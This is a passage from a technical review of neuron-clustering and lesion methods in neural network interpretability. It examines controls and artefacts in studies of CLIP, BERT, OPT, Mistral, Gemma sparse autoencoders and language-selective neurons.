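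Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found three features. When some features were much rarer than others, the most successful design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

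A positive control is a case where the structure is known to be present. Halves-MNIST comes close, but a network can solve that task without one-sided neurons. A better control for clustering would be a network with weights set by hand so that some neurons take input only from the left half of the image and others only from the right. If a method can't recover those groups, its failure to find groups in a trained network is little evidence that none exist.

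### More than one good grouping

A clustering that beats random sets also isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose half of a layer's neurons respond to the left side of the input and half to the right, and within each half, some respond to curved strokes and an equal number to straight ones. Grouping the neurons by side would beat random sets on one-sidedness, and grouping them by stroke would beat random sets on stroke selectivity. Both groupings are real, and comparing them with more random sets can't show which one is right.

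*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a related problem with lesions. Two neurons each copy the same input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Removing either one changes nothing, so the network's behaviour is equally consistent with explanations that use the first neuron, the second, or both. Switching on either neuron while the input is off turns the output on, which resolves the ambiguity by showing that each neuron can drive the output. Similarly, exciting a cluster directly may reveal a role that removing it does not.

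### Artefacts and controls

| Artefact | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated neurons must have similar maps | Sets made of a neuron and its closest neighbours; weight-based clusters | Weight-based clusters can share pixels by construction |
| Averaging weakens random maps | Average cosine and selectivity of individual neurons | Correlated pixels still blur the individual maps |
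| Sign alignment produces a one-sided average | Different starting signs; maps of individual neurons | Which average, if any, represents the set |
| The same images supply the clusters and the test | Separate images for each | Patterns shared by the whole dataset; copied neurons |
| A cluster's neurons share chance errors | Shuffled pairing of images and activations | Whether the cluster differs from the rest of its layer |
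| The structure was there before training | Untrained network | Effects of pruning and of the overall size of the weights |
| The structure comes from the values of the weights | Shuffled weights | Shuffling also changes how active the neurons are |
| Neighbouring pixels vary together | Pixels shuffled separately across images | How deeper layers treat such unusual inputs |
| The layer is informative but its neurons are not special | Rotated axes | Whether later layers use the neurons separately |
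| The cluster has unusually variable neurons | Random sets matched for variance | Matching may hide a real difference |
| Several groupings fit equally well | Clustering with other similarity measures | Which grouping best describes the computation |

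## Clusters in large vision and language models

Most current vision and language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, either image patches or tokens (words and parts of words). Some studies below use the neurons inside a layer's multilayer perceptron, while others use the coordinates of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next for every piece.

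Researchers have found groups of neurons in these models that seem to respond to computer code, grammar, or the main object in a photograph. Few studies that cluster neurons compare the clusters with random sets of neurons. This comparison is more common in studies that select neurons directly by what they respond to.

### What replaces a region in text

A position in a text has no fixed meaning, unlike a pixel position in images of centred digits. The fifth token can be a verb in one text and part of a name in another, so researchers usually group tokens or texts by a property other than position.

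| Substitute for a region | Example of a comparison | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token type | Nouns and other words | Word length or frequency |
| Position | Early and late tokens | Later tokens have more text before them |
| Topic | Texts about chemistry and texts about law | Specialist vocabulary |
| Data subset | Code from GitHub and emails | Punctuation and formatting |

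A researcher can code each property of the text as 1 where it applies and 0 elsewhere, then correlate these values with a neuron's activation. The resulting list of correlations is the text equivalent of a correlation map for images.

Comparing a neuron's average activation across datasets can also mislead. Suppose a neuron is active only on semicolons, which make up 4% of the tokens in a dataset of code and 0.2% of the tokens in a dataset of emails. Its average activation is 20 times as high on the code as on the emails, although the neuron detects only a punctuation mark.

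### From channels to image segments

*AlignedCut* (2024) links groups of channels in vision transformers to parts of photographs. The method clusters image patches rather than channels. To see how the two are connected, take four patches of a photograph of a dog and the activations of four channels (the numbers are invented):

| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
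| Dog's head | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's body | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Sky | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rows for the two dog patches have a cosine similarity of 0.89, and so do the rows for grass and sky. The similarity between a dog row and a background row is at most 0.43. Clustering the rows therefore separates the dog from the background, and colouring each patch by its cluster shows the two segments on the photograph. Keeping only the activations above 1.5 gives the channel clusters, which are channels 1 and 2 for the dog and channels 3 and 4 for the background.

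The real procedure analyzes CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, together with DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone. Channel 7 in one model has no particular relation to channel 7 in another, so the researchers first multiply each layer's activations by a learned matrix that puts them in a shared space. They train these matrices to predict one person's brain-scan responses to 10,000 photographs. They then take 1,000 ImageNet images and apply spectral clustering to the patches from all 12 layers of all three models, about 7.1 million patches. To display the result, they reduce each patch's 20 eigenvector entries to three numbers, which set its amounts of red, green and blue.

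In layer 5 of CLIP, layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 8 of MAE, foreground objects of different kinds share a colour that sets them apart from the background. By layer 9 of CLIP, different categories of object have different colours. The researchers also scored each CLIP layer by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true segments divided by the total area they cover. The score for separating figure from ground reached about 0.6 at layer 4 and then levelled off. The score for 20 object categories was about 0.2 at layer 4 and 0.5 at layers 9 and 10.

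These scores depend on the true labels, which the researchers use to compute an average set of eigenvector entries for each class. They then assign each patch to the most similar average and keep the best of ten thresholds. This is reasonable for comparing layers, which was their aim, but a method that had to find the segments without labels would probably score lower.

The researchers argue that a grouping is very unlikely to be accidental if it recurs across images, layers and models. Recurrence does make chance unlikely, but groupings could also recur because neighbouring patches look alike, photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, or all three models process the same photographs. The paper reports no tests on an untrained model or random sets of channels, so its evidence consists of pictures and comparisons between layers and models. The brain data probably didn't create the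 segments, since segmentation was slightly better before the researchers applied the learned matrices.

Random groups of channels might also separate the foreground from the background fairly well. If a dog differs from its background in hundreds of channels, a random tenth of them will usually separate the two, so the choice of channels would matter little. Even if the clusters are real, a group that responds to the foreground is selective for a feature rather than a region, because the foreground can be anywhere in the image.

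### Correlated neurons in BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues clustered neurons by correlated activity in two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They counted each of the 768 hidden-state coordinates in each of 13 layers as a neuron, which gave 9,984 neurons per model. They recorded the activations on about 44,000 tokens and applied hierarchical clustering with average linkage, using 1 − |r| as the distance, where r is the Pearson correlation between two neurons.

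To find out how many neurons carry the same information, they kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster and trained simple classifiers on those neurons for 11 language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. With a cut-off of 0.7, they could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

The discarded neurons can be quite different from the ones that were kept, because a cut-off of 0.7 allows groups to merge when the average correlation between them is only 0.3 in absolute value. At that correlation, one neuron accounts for just 9% of another's variance. The tasks may not need many neurons, since as few as 10 were enough to keep 97% of the accuracy when Dalvi and colleagues selected the best ones for each task.

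A random 15% of BERT's neurons might therefore do as well as one neuron from each cluster. The main text doesn't compare the two. The result is good evidence that most of the neurons are unnecessary for these tasks, but weak evidence that clustering is a good way to choose which ones to drop.

With a stricter cut-off of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers. Some of this probably comes from the architecture, because each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives. A coordinate in one layer therefore starts out as a copy of the same coordinate in the layer before. Repeating the analysis on an untrained model would show how much of the clustering comes from this copying.

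NeuroX, a software library for analysing neurons, includes the method with a default cut-off of 0.5. A neuron whose activation never changes has no defined correlation with other neurons, and the code sets the missing values to 0. This puts the neuron at distance 1 from all the others, so it forms its own cluster and the library keeps it as an independent neuron even though it carries no information. The library also has an alternative function that uses 1 − r as the distance instead of 1 − |r|. This function separates neurons with strong negative correlations, which the default version groups together, although the two should give identical results according to the documentation.

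In two of the studies of larger language models described earlier, Yu and colleagues group neurons by the texts they are active on, and Shilov and colleagues group them by the predictions they influence.

### Ten texts in OPT

In 2022, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers considered clustering a graph of the weights, as Filan and colleagues had done, but found this hard to apply to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention block's graph changes size with the length of the text, so there is no fixed graph to divide.

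The researchers compared the model's hidden states on ten texts rather than clustering neurons. The texts were four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. The researchers took the hidden states at ten positions near the end of each text and computed the cosine between every pair. In the last layers of the smaller model, the hidden states for the machine-learning papers were similar to one another, as were those for the pieces of Linux code. Those for the news articles had little in common.

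They also plotted the values of individual coordinates from layer to layer. Most showed no clear pattern, but coordinate 13 of the larger model separated the texts well. This isn't surprising with only ten texts. A coordinate that ordered the texts at random would keep the three categories completely apart one time in 700. The smaller model has 768 coordinates per layer, so about one per layer should do this by chance, and the larger model has more coordinates.

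The researchers reported no strong evidence either way, and the study had no random control. They proposed a much stricter test, which is to remove everything from a model except a supposed code-writing module and then give the model a passage of Shakespeare. If the module is real, the model should continue the passage with code.

### Data subsets in Mistral

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, studied a vision transformer and Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They looked for the neurons that matter for each of many data subsets. For images, these were 20 groups of classes from CIFAR-100. For text, they were collections such as GitHub code, medical articles and emails. They scored each neuron by

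average size of activation on the subset / average size of activation on general data.

They then removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the subset fell by a set amount, which was 20% for Mistral. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would select the neurons that are least active on the subset.)

Some of the results make sense. Removing the neurons selected for PubMed Central, a collection of medical articles, lowered Mistral's score on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original value, while many unrelated scores hardly changed. Other results are odd. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original value, while removing the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves lowered it only to 78%.

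The unrelated subsets are a useful control because they show that the lesions don't damage everything equally. But Pochinkov and colleagues did not compare these lesions with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

They also clustered each layer's neurons by their incoming weights, using a version of k-means that makes equal-sized clusters. This gave 96 clusters per layer in the vision model and 128 in Mistral. To test whether the neurons for a subset fall into a few clusters, they sorted the clusters by how many of these neurons each contained and plotted the running total. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and close to 1 if they are all in one cluster.

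Because of the sorting, randomly chosen neurons also give an area above 0.5. In a layer with 128 clusters of 112 neurons, selecting 3.4% of the neurons (the average for Mistral) at random puts an average of about 3.8 in each cluster, and chance variation alone gives an area of about 0.64. The measure therefore needs a baseline, and Pochinkov and colleagues used one randomly initialised copy of each model. The trained models generally had larger areas, especially in the early layers of the vision model and in the early and late layers of Mistral.

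They measured how many of the neurons selected for one subset were also selected for another. The pattern of overlaps was similar in the trained and random models, although the amounts differed. Training did change some of the pattern; for example, the neurons selected for two groups of vehicle classes overlapped little in the random model and much more in the trained one.

Pochinkov and colleagues take the similar patterns as evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that training builds on useful structures already present in the random starting weights. However, the trained models didn't start from these random models, so the comparison can't show that training kept any particular structure. A simpler explanation is that similar subsets share words or colours, and even a random network responds similarly to similar inputs. This would fit Heap and colleagues'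 results with random language models.

### Features that occur together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Using 50,000 documents, they counted two features as occurring together if both were active within the same 256-token block. Using blocks makes sense because features for related topics may rarely be active on the same token.

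They turned the counts into similarities in several ways. The phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, matched the features' geometry best. Suppose two features are each active in 10 of 100 blocks. If they share eight blocks, phi is 0.78. If they share one, as expected by chance, phi is 0. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which both features are active or both are inactive, would be 96% in the first case and still 82% in the second.

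Spectral clustering into two groups separated features mostly active on code and mathematics from features mostly active on English text. With three groups, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

Li, Michaud and colleagues then found that features that occur together also tend to point in similar directions in the model's activation space. When they clustered the features again by direction, the two clusterings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, and it did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions.

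These tests don't show that the clusters follow document types more than random clusters would. For each block, the researchers picked the cluster with the largest share of its features active, then counted how often each cluster was picked for each type of document. Random clusters can look specialised on this measure. Suppose every code block activates the same 101 features and every English block activates another 101. A random split of all the features into two equal clusters puts at least 51 of the code features in one cluster, so that cluster is picked for every code block. One cluster is also picked for every English block, and about half the time it is the other one, which makes the two random clusters look perfectly specialised.

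Real blocks vary much more than this, and the clusters probably reflect a difference between code and prose. But the paper doesn't compare them with random clusters, so the evidence for what each cluster specialises in is a chart of document types.

Clustering by correlation can also miss groups of features that belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares features with place cells in the brain, each of which is active when an animal is in a particular location. Features might cover a continuous quantity in the same way, each active over a small range. For example, a feature for the 1850s and one for the 1950s would rarely be active on the same token, so their correlation across tokens would be slightly negative, even though both help the model represent dates.

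### Comparing selected neurons with random ones

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, selected neurons with a comparison that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long. For each neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, they computed a t statistic, which is the difference between its average activations on the sentences and on the made-up strings, divided by the standard error of that difference. They called the highest-scoring neurons, up to 1% of the total, the model's language network. In a Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, 1% is about 1,300 neurons.

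They set these neurons to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Given "The quick brown fox", all five models in their examples produced nonsense. When the researchers removed the same number of random neurons instead, four of the five continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and the other came close. On three language benchmarks, removing 0.125% of the neurons lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random neurons.

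For each model, AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three random sets from all the remaining neurons. These sets match the language neurons in number but not in layer, so part of the difference could come from the layers.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) raise another objection. A few neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the contrast selects such neurons, setting them to zero would harm performance whether or not they have anything to do with language.

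This is a good reason to distrust the lesions, but the contrast may not favour these neurons. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 20 also multiplies the standard error by 20, so its t statistic stays the same. Neurons with very large activations could still score highly for other reasons. Comparing the lesions with random sets matched for both layer and activation size would be a better test.

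AlKhamissi and colleagues also selected neurons for demanding reasoning and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Compared with removing random neurons, removing those for demanding reasoning had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and removing those for reasoning about beliefs did so in only four of ten.

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to perform a task. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with activations from a similar prompt that has a different answer, which is less disruptive than setting them to zero. They did this for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. The median intersection over union was 0.15 between circuits for different grammar and word-form tasks, and 0.11 between those circuits and circuits for tasks such as factual recall.

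This is little evidence for one shared language network, although the overlaps are well above chance. Two random circuits containing 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's connections, the average sizes for two of the tasks, would have an overlap score of about 0.006. When the researchers used a circuit from one task to perform another, circuits for grammar and word forms did better on each other's tasks than on the other tasks. So the conclusion depends partly on how one measures similarity.

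The closest match to Hod and colleagues' control is in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025). The researchers selected 5,228 of a language model's 458,752 neurons for their role in grammar. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. Neither the number of neurons nor their layers can therefore explain the difference, but the comparison does not rule out an effect of unusually large activations.

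*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1% of units for various grammatical phenomena in seven language models. Removing them reduced performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. To measure consistency, the researchers also selected units from two separate sets of sentences and compared the overlap with the 0.01% of all units expected by chance. Removing units did not have a significantly larger effect for phenomena whose units were more consistent.

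In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing hidden-state units selected for grammar lowered accuracy, but removing random hidden-state units lowered it by nearly as much. Removing random units from the attention and multilayer-perceptron blocks together caused a drop of less than 1%. Using those units as the control would therefore have made the selected hidden-state units look far more special than they were.

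Researchers can also use neurons selected for something else, rather than random neurons, as a control. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons for Chinese and English in 17 models, ranking them by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's prediction error. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English-selective neurons did not reliably harm English more. When the results for both languages were combined, removal harmed the targeted language more in all 17 models. The asymmetry between the languages reversed when the neurons were ranked another way, so it seems to depend more on how the researchers chose the neurons than on how the models process the two languages.
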